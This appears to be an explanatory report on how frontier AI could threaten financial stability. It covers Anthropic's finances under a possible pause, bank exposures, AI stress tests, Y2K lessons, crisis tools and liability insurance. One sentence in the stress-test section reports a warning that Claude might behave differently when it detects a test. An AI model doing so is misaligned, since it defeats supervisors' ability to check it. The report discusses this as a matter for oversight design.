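Anthropic has told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic would presumably keep some of that revenue in a pause, because customers usually switch to the newest Claude when there is one, and many would keep using an older one if there wasn't. How many would stay depends on whether rivals also had to pause.

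### How a pause would reach lenders and suppliers

Anthropic owns little of the equipment it uses. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that Anthropic's promise to pay lets other companies finance the construction. If lenders doubted that promise, some builders would struggle to borrow even if Anthropic had not missed a payment.

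A deal announced in October shows who might lose money. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, Broadcom has to cover the shortfall up to that level. For example, if $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $23.5 billion and the financiers would lose the remaining $16.5 billion.

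The resale price would probably be lowest when the guarantee was most needed. The chips are Google's specialised design, and an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA considers them harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's. If one developer paused, its rivals might want the equipment, but far fewer would if every developer had to stop training larger models. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School thinks guarantees like this one may make individual lenders safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

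Many of the companies involved also depend on Anthropic in more than one way. Google and Amazon each own stakes in it worth over $100 billion, sell it computing power and resell its models. When Anthropic went public, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and TSMC together bought another $26 billion of its shares in a private sale. Evan LeFlore of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, said in Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* that suppliers buy Anthropic's stock, Anthropic spends the money with them, and they treat the revenue as proof of demand.

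Customers outside the circle pay Anthropic billions of dollars for its models, so this circular financing isn't necessarily a sham. But a pause would hit the same companies several times. If AI proves less profitable than expected, the IMF fears a "triple whammy" in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue never arrives. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon make up about 19% of the future business that Amazon's cloud division has under contract. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

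The Bank of England warned in November that AI financing was growing and was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. It estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The AI industry is borrowing more than the British government if chipmakers and data-centre operators are included.

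The hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. These commitments are promises that a company doesn't record as debt, such as a guarantee of another company's loan. They make it hard for outsiders to tell who would have to pay if AI revenue fell short.

The Bank of England was writing about disappointing revenue in general, not a safety pause. But in July it had said that the success of investors' bets on AI depended partly on widespread profitable adoption and easy access to finance, Cyprus Mail reported, and a long pause could damage both. It is somewhat reassuring that when Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week in November, the trouble hardly spread to other markets.

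### What a delay would do to Anthropic's cash

Some public investors have started to ask about this. In October New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Amodei to postpone the share offering until Anthropic had dealt with safety and governance concerns, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. In November six US state financial officers sent a letter asking for analyses of delays of 6, 12 and 24 months. This request is more useful than asking whether a company takes safety seriously, because other people can check the figures in the answer.

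Anthropic's published figures allow a rough estimate of its funds. It had $131.9 billion at the end of September. Before it raised the price and size of its offering, it expected to receive $84.6 billion from the offering and the private sale, after fees and the part that went to existing shareholders. The total is at least $216.5 billion, not counting $14.8 billion of unused credit.

The estimate assumes that the delay began on 1 October 2026 and that Anthropic pays the $70.7 billion due in the first year evenly over that year. For the second year, it assumes payments of $117 billion, which spreads the remaining amount due evenly to the end of 2030. That figure is probably too high, because the payments grow over time. The estimate also assumes that Anthropic's other costs stay at the third-quarter rate of about $7.7 billion a quarter, and that it buys no extra computing at short notice,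 leaves the SpaceX contracts as soon as it can, and borrows nothing. The table shows how much money it would have left, in billions of dollars.

| Length of delay | Revenue stays at third-quarter level | Revenue halves | Revenue stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 200 | 183 | 166 |
| 12 months | 183 | 149 | 115 |
| 24 months | 103 | 35 | −33 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic could survive a year without revenue. Two years would use up all its money, but revenue would stop entirely only if customers lost access to its existing models as well as new ones. The estimate leaves out interest and taxes. It also leaves out the possibility that frightened lenders would demand better terms, which could matter more.

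Anthropic could avoid very little of the first year's bill, which it reported at the time as $69.8 billion. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts about $45.8 billion of this as longer-term commitments and $4.3 billion as conditional or cancellable. The remaining $20 billion or so is presumably owed mostly to SpaceX. A full year of SpaceX's computing at $3.1 billion a month would cost $37 billion, so the total seems to include only what Anthropic must pay before it can leave in April and May. If so, Anthropic could avoid only the $4.3 billion, about 6% of the bill.

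Anthropic might be able to cancel more payments in later years, when another $209.5 billion of conditional payments fall due. If at least $33 billion of that was due in the second year and Anthropic could cancel it, the shortfall in the table would disappear. A 24-month delay announced early would cost Anthropic less than two 12-month delays announced one after the other, because it would have time to cancel contracts.

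### Why money might make waiting easier

The table supports an argument that finance does not prevent a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had most of it. A company with that much in reserve can afford to hold a model back for six months, while one that needed to raise money every quarter might have to release it to impress investors. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its computing around a pessimistic growth forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand falls short.

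Public shareholders could not easily force a release either. The founders control most ordinary votes, and Anthropic has told investors that it may slow or stop development if the risks exceed its safeguards. But Mowshowitz also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone, because it thinks most of the measures it favours have to apply across the industry. So Anthropic may be able to afford a pause but still not choose one, more because of competition than debt.

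A pause by every AI developer would affect finance differently from a pause by one company. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would lose customers, but rivals might take over its computers and the owners would still get their rent. If every developer stopped, customers would have no newer models to switch to, so Anthropic's revenue might hold up fairly well. The bigger losses would then fall on the companies that make chips and build data centres for models nobody was allowed to train. Their size would depend on what the order banned. A ban only on training stronger models would free computers to serve existing customers, and Anthropic had so many customers in the third quarter that it bought $5 billion of extra computing at short notice.

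The closest thing to a test so far is the June order, which led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone. The forecasting company FutureSearch published one forecaster's estimates from before and after the order. The median forecast for Anthropic's annual revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The pessimistic forecast of the company's value 90 days after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, although the median hardly moved. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, warned that the government could now shut the company down, yet investors paid a record sum for the shares five months later. This suggests that investors will accept the possibility of a short interruption, but it is little evidence of how they would react to the possibility of a long one.

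### What regulators could do

A supervisor could ask banks to stress-test against a government-ordered pause, for example one in which several governments ban the training of stronger models for a year. Banks would estimate their losses on loans to developers, data-centre builders and chip companies, and on loans secured by shares in these companies. The state financial officers' letter comes close to proposing such a test, but applying it to banks is an inference from their request, not a published plan of any central bank.

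The results would help people decide whether to order a pause. If the banks could absorb the losses, a developer would find it harder to argue that slowing down would cause a financial crisis. If they couldn't, supervisors could ask them to hold more capital before a pause became necessary. Supervisors would have to explain carefully that the scenario was not a forecast, because investors might otherwise expect a ban and sell.

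To run such a test, supervisors would need to know which borrowers depend on which AI developers. Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion to a builder whose only tenant is Anthropic, $2 billion to a company that leases chips to Anthropic, and $1 billion to a hedge fund, with AI shares as collateral. The three borrowers look separate, but the bank could lose money on all $4 billion if Anthropic stopped paying. The Bank of England has complained that AI financing is opaque, and Senator Warren asked in an October letter how much of Anthropic's growth was circular. Requiring lenders to report their linked exposures to each developer would address both concerns, but this too is an inference, and neither the Bank nor Warren has proposed it.

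International standards already limit how much a bank can lend to one borrower or a group of connected borrowers, generally to 25% of the bank's core capital. Two companies may count as connected if one gets at least half its income from the other. A bank would therefore probably have to combine its loans to the builder with a single tenant and its loans to Anthropic, but SpaceX, which gets about a third of its revenue from one customer, would not meet that test. The cap is also loose, since a bank with $200 billion of core capital could lend $50 billion to a single group, and the cap doesn't apply to bond funds or private lenders.

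Regulators could set a lower cap for the AI industry as a whole or extend the cap to other lenders. This proposal is also an inference, and it has the most obvious risk of backfiring. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI research from advertising, so tighter credit would hurt developers that have no other business. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and Yeni Şafak reports that a Chinese open-weight model costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. If tighter credit left Anthropic unable to afford the computers it rents from SpaceX, they would return to a competitor, the company that develops Grok. A modest cap makes sense to protect banks, but there is little reason to think it would make AI development more careful.

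Governments could also say in advance that they won't rescue AI developers or their lenders. A company is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to save it. Lenders who expect a rescue charge less interest and scrutinize the company less, which lets it borrow more and makes its collapse more damaging. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might help guarantee the financing of AI chips, then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place.

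His reasoning works for a company that fails because its products are bad, but not for a pause that hits every developer at once, when the pressure for a rescue would be greatest. Lenders may not believe the promise anyway, because in September 2008 American officials let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail and rescued AIG a day later. Lenders would have more reason to believe it if supervisors had already tested the banks against a pause and found they could absorb the losses.

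Refusing to help also works against safety, because developers and lenders have more reason to fight a pause if they know they will bear its whole cost. A government could offer emergency loans to developers that it ordered to stop, but developers that expected such loans would have less reason to keep cash in reserve. The government might avoid the worst of both problems by promising only to keep essential services such as payments running during a pause, leaving shareholders and lenders to take their losses.

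## How can banks and markets be prepared for a severe AI event?

Keeping payments running through a crisis is already the main aim of what supervisors call operational resilience. Capital rules require a bank to be able to absorb a loss, while operational resilience rules require it to be able to restore a service soon after it fails. Supervisors assume that such failures will happen. In a July letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Bailey (2026) called the British approach "already predicated on the assumption of disruption".

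A British bank starts by identifying its important business services. These are the ones whose disruption could threaten the bank's own soundness or the stability of the financial system, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). For example, paying salaries for employers would qualify. For each service, the bank sets an "impact tolerance", the longest outage it could allow before the harm became intolerable. It then maps the people, computers and suppliers that the service depends on, and tests whether it could restore the service in time after a "severe but plausible" shock. Banks had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within these limits.

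For payments, the Financial Policy Committee has used its own limit, the end of the day a payment is due. That limit suits a simple outage better than an attack on the data. After a 2022 test in which banks had to deal with corrupted payment records, the committee accepted that rushing to meet the limit could do more harm than missing it. A bank that restarts with bad records may send a lot of money to the wrong people.

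### A three-day outage, step by step

Suppose six banks use the same AI company's model to check payments for fraud, and the company shuts the service off because it suspects an intrusion.

The six banks normally send £50 billion of payments a day. Their older screening software can check only £30 billion, so £20 billion is late by Monday evening. A seventh bank has never bought anything from the AI company. It still pays out £3 billion a day, but receives only £1.8 billion of the £3 billion that the six banks owe it. The table shows the position at the end of each day, in billions of pounds.

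| | Late payments at the six banks | Cash at the seventh bank |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outage | 0 | 2.0 |
| Monday | 20 | 0.8 |
| Tuesday | 40 | −0.4 |
| Wednesday | 60 | −1.6 |

Few customers notice anything on Monday. On Tuesday some people don't get their wages, so they miss their rent, and a few investment funds miss margin calls. By Wednesday customers try to move their savings to other banks, but the transfers join the same queue, so customers go to cash machines instead. The seventh bank runs out of money, although its loans are sound and its computers work.

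The central bank can deal with this by keeping the settlement system open late, telling the public that the missing payments are delayed, not lost, and lending the seventh bank £1.6 billion against its mortgages. The Federal Reserve did something similar in November 1985, when it lent the Bank of New York more than $20 billion overnight after a software fault left the bank paying for government bonds that it could not deliver to the buyers.

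When the AI company restores its service on Thursday, the six banks can process at most £60 billion of payments a day, and £50 billion of that is new payments. They need six working days to clear the backlog, so a three-day outage causes nine days of late payments.

Planning would help more than the loan. If £15 billion of each day's payments are urgent, such as wages, benefits and margin calls, the older software could handle all of them and still have spare capacity. But the banks would have to agree beforehand which payments are urgent and build systems that can identify them. If they processed payments in order of arrival, 40% of the urgent ones would be late too.

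An intruder who had altered the banks' records would be much harder to deal with. Many American banks belong to Sheltered Harbor, an industry scheme whose members store a protected copy of their customers' account data every night. A bank could use Sunday's copy to tell customers what they had on Sunday, but it would still have to reconstruct Monday's payments.

The model might also keep running but make errors. Members of the AI Consortium, a group of firms and experts that advises the Bank of England and the FCA, pointed out that trouble could spread within minutes of a provider's outage, but that similar errors at many firms might go unnoticed until someone compared the firms. If the fraud model began to block one legitimate payment in a hundred at all six banks, each bank might dismiss the problem as a temporary fluctuation.

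### What the authorities did in 2026

On 1 April, Breeden told the Treasury Committee that financial firms had not yet adopted more advanced kinds of AI in a way that would present systemic risk. She added that the risk was likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", and that the Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. Her finding concerned firms' own use of AI. After Anthropic announced Mythos later that month, attention moved to how outsiders might use it against firms.

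The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury responded with their joint statement in May. They wrote that frontier models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost, and that firms which had neglected basic security would become increasingly exposed. They wanted boards to understand the risk, and firms to replace software that its makers no longer support, automate some repairs and consider whether they have suitable insurance. They added in a footnote that the statement introduces no new expectations, so regulators could act against a bank that ignored it only if the bank was also breaking an existing rule.

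However, the older rules can become stricter without being rewritten. Bailey argued in July that frontier AI "raises the bar" for what counts as a severe but plausible scenario. A bank that passed its tests in 2025 by recovering from an attack on itself alone might now have to show that it could recover while its competitors and main supplier were also down. He said the Bank was considering whether the present standard of recovery was good enough, and that its system-wide cyber tests would probably put more weight on disruption at many firms at once. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs has published two AI attack scenarios for firms to practise.

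Breeden went further in her June speech at the European Central Bank's conference in Sintra, asking whether authorities should set stronger recovery requirements for firms hit by cyber attacks, according to MLex's *Regulators should check whether current rules are fit for AI* (2026). Central Banking's *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks* reports that she also wanted supervisors to test for failures at several firms together. In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers called the speech a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were enough.

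The law firm Burges Salmon picked out two other ideas from the speech, a regulatory framework designed for autonomous agents and "kill switches" to protect markets from them. A kill switch would be useful if thousands of agents were drawing on their firms' credit lines on the same morning. But if those agents also paid the firms' bills, switching them off would interrupt those payments. A rule on kill switches should probably therefore also require firms to keep people who can take over.

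The most concrete commitment is a consultation by the Bank and the PRA on new rules for cyber and technology risk, which will take frontier AI into account, according to UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks. Binding requirements may take a year or more, because regulators consult before they write final rules and then usually give firms time to comply.

Euro area banks are already required by law to do more of this. Under DORA, the most important firms must let testers imitate real attackers against their live systems at least every three years. Firms must also send a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major. In 2024, the ECB tested 109 banks on a scenario in which their defences had failed and an attack had damaged the databases of their core systems. It made 28 of them carry out a real recovery and show the evidence. The test is a good model for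 an AI scenario because supervisors don't have to decide how the attacker got in.

American standards are strict for only a few firms. Since 2003 regulators have expected the main clearing and settlement organisations to aim to recover within two hours. A 2020 paper encouraged the largest banks to set their own limits on disruption, but created no new requirement. Banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours. The Treasury's two best-known responses to Mythos were the meeting with bank chiefs and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws. These added coordination but set no deadlines for recovery.

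### How to build a stress test for AI

When banks run a stress test for a recession, they can use long records of defaults. For an AI stress test, the supervisor first has to find out which models firms use, for which decisions, and who could overrule the models. It then has to estimate how the models would behave in conditions that are new to all of them, and how they would react to one another.

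The Bank of England hopes to learn this from its simulated markets. According to Breeden's April letter, the simulations could also be used to test whether giving trading agents different objectives would stop them from herding. For example, a fund might tell its agent to earn as much as possible but to sell more slowly when prices are already falling fast. A fund that did this alone would lose money, so a regulator would probably have to require it of everyone.

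In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) suggest that supervisors test the models that banks and funds actually use. A supervisor's system would connect directly to the firms' systems, send them a hypothetical fall in the market and record how each would respond. The firms would not have to hand over their data. If 40 of 50 funds' models responded by selling, the supervisor would know of a danger that no single fund could see. The method depends on models responding the same way in a test as in a crisis, and Anthropic has warned its own investors that Claude might behave differently when it detects a test.

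The most detailed proposal of 2026 is based on how similar firms' models are. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk: A Unified Model*, start from investors whose AI systems share part of their errors. Prices respond to the investors' trades, and the systems then learn from prices that their own predictions helped to move. The strength of this feedback is

*r* = (*φ* × *ρ* × *β*) / *λ*′

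where *φ* (phi) is the share of investors using AI, *ρ* (rho) is how closely their signals agree, *β* (beta) is how strongly predictions feed back into what they predict, and *λ*′ (lambda) measures how much trades move prices, after allowing for the feedback. Each round of losses causes another round *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.15, an initial loss of £10 billion is followed by £1.5 billion, then £0.2 billion and so on, for a total of £11.8 billion. If *r* is 0.35, the total is £15.4 billion.

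Meng and Chen's "AI Monoculture Index" is the numerator of the fraction. Their estimates of 0.70 for *φ*, 0.60 for *ρ* and 0.28 for *β* give an index of about 0.12. A supervisor could track the index and stress-test firms by assuming that all their models make the same large error at once. Meng and Chen would also require extra capital for highly correlated models, and they tentatively suggest a ceiling of 0.5 on *ρ* for the most important institutions.

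They tested the idea on the quarterly holdings that large American investors reported between 2013 and 2024. Portfolios became about 12% more alike after 2016. During market stress, the returns of investors they classed as AI users stayed almost as close together as in calm periods, while other investors' returns spread out by about 40%. One would expect this if AI users make the same mistakes, though the period contains few crises.

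The index could help supervisors decide which firms to question, but it is too uncertain to determine any firm's capital requirement. It leaves out *λ*′, so the same reading of 0.12 is compatible with losses growing by 18% or by 54%. The estimate that 70% of investors use AI comes from the trend towards similar portfolios, which is part of what the model is supposed to explain. That estimate also seems inconsistent with the survey in which very few asset managers had given AI authority over trades. Finally, quarterly filings can't show what happens within a single afternoon.

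### Why past attacks are a poor guide

Most stress tests take a past event and make it worse. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that this approach will mislead supervisors about cyber attacks. They model an attacker who chooses between an ordinary firm and a supplier that many firms share. The shared supplier is better defended, and attacking it brings a stronger response from governments, so the attacker prefers it only if enough firms depend on it. In their illustration, a criminal who wants money prefers the shared supplier once it serves 36 firms, while an attacker who wants to cause damage, such as a hostile state, prefers it once it serves five.

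Most attacks on record come from criminals, who have good reason to avoid the targets that could bring down the financial system. Suppose that 5% of attacks come from people who want to cause damage, and that 80% of those succeed against a shared supplier. Then the worst 4% of outcomes all come from these successful attacks, and the other 96% can't be used to estimate how bad they would be. Collecting more data wouldn't help much, because the most dangerous attackers may leave no record until they strike. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that supervisors should set a scenario themselves instead of fitting one to past attacks. Supervisors would start by assuming that the whole system has failed, then work backwards to what could cause it.

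In one model of defensive AI, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between attacks that monitoring can catch and attacks that it can't catch and nobody can undo, such as corrupting a ledger after payments have settled. As banks spend more on monitoring, the attacker moves effort to the second kind. In one example, the share of the attacker's effort going to these attacks rises from 14% to almost 100%, and the harm they do more than doubles.

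This result assumes that an attacker's effort is fixed. A criminal who finds that most of his attacks fail may give up, in which case monitoring reduces both kinds of harm. The result is more convincing for a state with a standing team of hackers. Nagaraj and Lee object to relying on AI to spot attacks, but not to using it to remove weaknesses beforehand. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox would count as removing weaknesses, as would a payment limit that an agent cannot exceed.

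Banks that buy the same monitoring model also share its blind spots, so an attacker who finds one at one bank can exploit it at all of them. Averaging more monitors doesn't remove the errors they share. If the errors of different monitors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten monitors reduces the error variance to 37% of a single monitor's, but averaging a thousand reduces it only to 30%.

Dividing a network into isolated parts limits how far an attack can spread. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, splitting the network into four cuts an attack's reach from 80% of firms to 20%. But an attacker who gets into all four parts still reaches 80%, so the separation protects firms much less if the parts share passwords or a supplier.

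### The millennium bug

Regulators have prepared the entire financial system for a possible computer failure once before. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might have read the year as 1900 and miscalculated interest or rejected valid cards.

American regulators examined every bank, savings institution and credit union they supervised, as well as major software suppliers. For this work, Congress gave the credit-union regulator temporary power over suppliers, which lapsed in 2001. Banks had to finish testing and installing repairs to their critical systems by the end of June 1999. By late that year, examiners rated more than 99% of them satisfactory.

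In 1998 the SEC told listed companies to disclose how ready they were for the Year 2000 computer problem, what the work cost, the risks they faced and their contingency plans. Companies feared that frank answers would be used against them in lawsuits, so Congress passed a law that year limiting the use of such statements in court. Members of the AI Consortium have asked for more standardised reporting of AI incidents, but a bank's lawyers may be reluctant to let it describe its own. A law like the 1998 one might make banks more willing to tell one another about AI failures.

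The Federal Reserve prepared for panic as well as faulty software. It planned to increase its stock of banknotes by $50 billion, to about $200 billion, in case people emptied their accounts. It opened a special facility to lend to banks at 1.5 percentage points above its target interest rate. It also sold bond dealers options to borrow from it around the new year at a rate fixed in advance. Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang later found that the options calmed dealers' fears and reduced the premium investors paid for the safest government bonds.

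Very little went wrong. The US Commerce Department had estimated the cost to American business and government at about $100 billion, and people soon asked whether the spending had been worth it. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea had started late and spent much less, yet had few problems. Many American schools and small firms that had done almost nothing also had few problems. He thought most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

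Defenders of the effort reply that programmers found and fixed real faults, and that countries that did little benefited from software that suppliers had repaired for everyone. Regulators could have been more selective, because a school can reasonably wait for its timetable software to break before fixing it, though doing the same with a settlement system would be reckless. Some New York firms also thought their plans for 2000 helped them recover after the attacks of September 2001.

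Banks knew about the Y2K defect, and the date it would take effect, years ahead. A bank could set its clocks forward, see what failed, fix it and be finished, because nobody was looking for new faults to exploit in the meantime. An AI-enabled attack could come at any time and may use a flaw that nobody has found, and the attacker can respond to the repairs. Examining every bank once would therefore achieve much less against AI than it did against Y2K in 1999.

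The nearest equivalent today to preparing for a severe AI event is replacing vulnerable cryptography. Banks can list where they use such cryptography, regulators can set a deadline for replacing it, and examiners can check whether each bank has met the deadline. Examiners would need to check small banks too, since they often rely on the same few software suppliers.

### When a crisis moves faster than officials

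The Federal Reserve had years to design its facilities for 2000, but Danielsson and Uthemann expect that AI could compress a crisis from days or weeks into minutes or hours. In their account, a bank facing a shock must decide whether to stay in the market or run, and the first to run gets the best price. AI systems make that decision quickly and from similar information. If they all stay, they absorb the shock and markets look calmer than before, but they may also all run before officials have time to confer.

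Suppose a bank owns £10 billion of bonds when a scare begins. Selling at once would cost it £0.2 billion. Waiting would cost it nothing if the scare passes and £3 billion if there is a crisis. It should sell if it puts the chance of a crisis above about 7%. Now suppose the central bank has promised to lend against the bonds, so that the bank would lose only £1 billion in a crisis. The threshold rises to 20%, and many scares that would have caused a run no longer do, even though the central bank has not lent anything.

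Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to commit in advance to lend automatically when market indicators cross a set threshold. Some large firms that aren't banks might also qualify. The central bank would fix the collateral terms beforehand to protect itself and discourage recklessness.

Customers using their phones withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023, and the bank could not move enough collateral to the Federal Reserve in time to borrow what it needed. The liquidity rule for large banks requires enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of assumed withdrawals, but those assumptions would not hold in a faster run.

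A purely automatic trigger could be manipulated, though. A trader who knew the threshold could try to push prices across it, and an attacker who could falsify prices might set off billions of dollars in lending. The options the Federal Reserve sold to prepare for the year 2000 date change may be a better model. They committed the Fed in advance to lend, but only if a dealer chose to use them and paid a penalty rate.

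Trading halts work best against panic or a false signal. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, they close until the next day. The 7% fall triggered a halt on four days in March 2020, and markets kept working. Halts are much less useful when investors need to sell to pay their debts, because those debts still fall due while the exchange is closed. They also can't help if nobody trusts the prices or records when trading resumes.

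Slowing trading down may be worse than stopping it. When Meng and Chen simulated "speed bumps" that delayed some orders, the fast AI traders withdrew, the slower ones couldn't replace them, and the worst losses grew. Of the measures they tested, limiting how far firms relied on AI for decisions worked best, reducing price swings by 26%. Meng and Chen also propose quarterly drills in which staff practise overriding the system, as airline pilots practise flying by hand.

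Staff can process the most urgent payments by hand, but very few others. If a clerk can handle 200 payments a day, ten clerks can handle 2,000 large ones. Britain's instant-payment system carries more than ten million a day, which would take more than 50,000 clerks. Shops have managed without card machines for short periods, as in the last days of 1999, when a date fault stopped about 10,000 of them in Britain and retailers used paper slips until the new year. Cash also works without a network, but authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland advise households to keep only enough for about three days. In a blackout lasting weeks, shops would run out of food however much cash people had.

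Central bank lending can last longer than either, provided that someone can verify that the borrowers are solvent. If an attack had corrupted the records of several large banks, the central bank would not know which of them could repay, or whether the mortgages they offered as collateral existed. It could still lend if the government agreed to bear the losses. If its own settlement system were also down, it could do little except distribute banknotes.

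A more drastic option is for governments to close every bank temporarily. President Roosevelt did this for a week in March 1933, while officials sorted the sound banks from the rest. Companies and towns printed their own temporary money, and when the banks reopened, people brought back much of the cash they had hoarded. After an AI-enabled attack, a closure could give banks time to compare their records and rebuild their computers. To reopen safely, they would also have to make sure the attacker no longer had access, a step that wasn't needed in 1933.

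## Can insurance and liability make AI developers bear the cost?

Banks and taxpayers would pay for most of the preparation for a severe AI event, while the developer whose model caused it might pay for only a small part of the damage. This is partly because of limited liability, under which a company's owners can lose only what they invested.

A developer worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed, might run a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm would be $200 billion, but the owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss would be at most $15 billion, or 7.5% of the total. A safeguard that cost $20 billion and halved the risk would prevent $100 billion of harm on average but save the owners at most $7.5 billion, so directors who thought only of shareholders would reject it.

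Smaller companies have an even weaker incentive. A developer worth $15 billion that took the same risk would face less than a tenth of 1% of the cost. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay the damages a court might order.

These figures also hold only if the victims would win in court. Under the usual rule, negligence, they would have to show that the developer had been careless. Under strict liability, which American courts apply to blasting with explosives, they would only have to show that the developer's activity caused the harm.

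### What compulsory insurance would change

If the law made the developer buy insurance for the whole $20 trillion, a fair premium would be $200 billion, and the safeguard would cut it to $100 billion. The owners would then spend $20 billion on the safeguard to save $100 billion in premiums. The premium makes them pay now for damages they might otherwise never pay. The insurance has to be compulsory, because a company gains nothing by insuring against claims it could escape through bankruptcy.

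No insurer could sell such a policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that even the best-insured companies, such as airlines and nuclear operators, have no more than $20 billion of cover. All American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare funds. A $20 billion policy would cost the developer in the example about $200 million before the insurer's expenses, and would raise the developer's share of the expected cost from 7.5% to 7.6%.

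At that scale, insurance would have to work mainly through what insurers demand. They can refuse cover to a company that lacks certain safeguards, inspect it during the year, and reject a claim if it broke the terms. Many cyber insurers, for example, insist that customers use a second check besides a password when logging in. But insurance creates moral hazard, the temptation to take less care because someone else will pay. Insurance makes an activity safer only if the insurers' demands reduce risk more than that temptation increases it.

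### When insurers have reduced harm

Trout finds that insurers can improve safety most when an accident would be rare, very large and harmful to outsiders. People who live near a chemical plant can't put pressure on its owner the way customers can by no longer buying a product that keeps failing. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made companies more careful, while insurance for small, frequent pollution has sometimes made them less careful.

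Insurers also try harder when they have a few large customers. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Insurers usually approach a new kind of risk by selling small policies first and learning from the claims, but this is too risky if the first claim might bankrupt them. They have done worst with harm that appears decades later. By the time workers fell ill from asbestos, some of the companies responsible no longer existed, and it was too late for higher premiums to prevent the harm.

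Unclear liability law can stop insurance from reducing harm at all, because an insurer can lower its payments by helping its customer avoid blame instead of preventing harm. After some cyber attacks, lawyers hired through insurers have kept investigation findings confidential so that victims could not use them in court. Under negligence law, a single insurer covering a whole industry might even prefer low safety standards, because courts judge carelessness partly by what other companies do. Trout therefore favours strict liability.

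His best historical case is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. A 1981 study calculated from its premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned study had estimated once every 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate. This shows that insurers could price the risk, but it is weaker evidence that they reduced it, because federal inspectors were visiting the same plants.

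Insurers have also coped with large cyber attacks. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers' claims that year came to 32% of their premiums. They had written their policies with low limits and many exclusions.

Insurers' record on pandemics is mixed. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses against interruption had not expected long lockdowns, and courts ruled that some had failed to exclude them from their policies. The industry did not anticipate a terrorist attack on the scale of 11 September 2001. Until then, American insurers had generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

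Trout concludes that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they recognise it, even with little data, but fail badly when they haven't thought of it. Insurers now recognise the danger of AI-enabled hacking, but they may not have thought of a new kind of accident involving thousands of interacting agents.

### A mandate for frontier developers

Trout concludes that insurance could do a lot of good in frontier AI, but not if the market is left to itself. He warns against a law that makes many companies buy perhaps $100 million of general AI cover. Insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes, and spend little on inspection. The biggest developers would use "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, so no outsider would inspect the developers.

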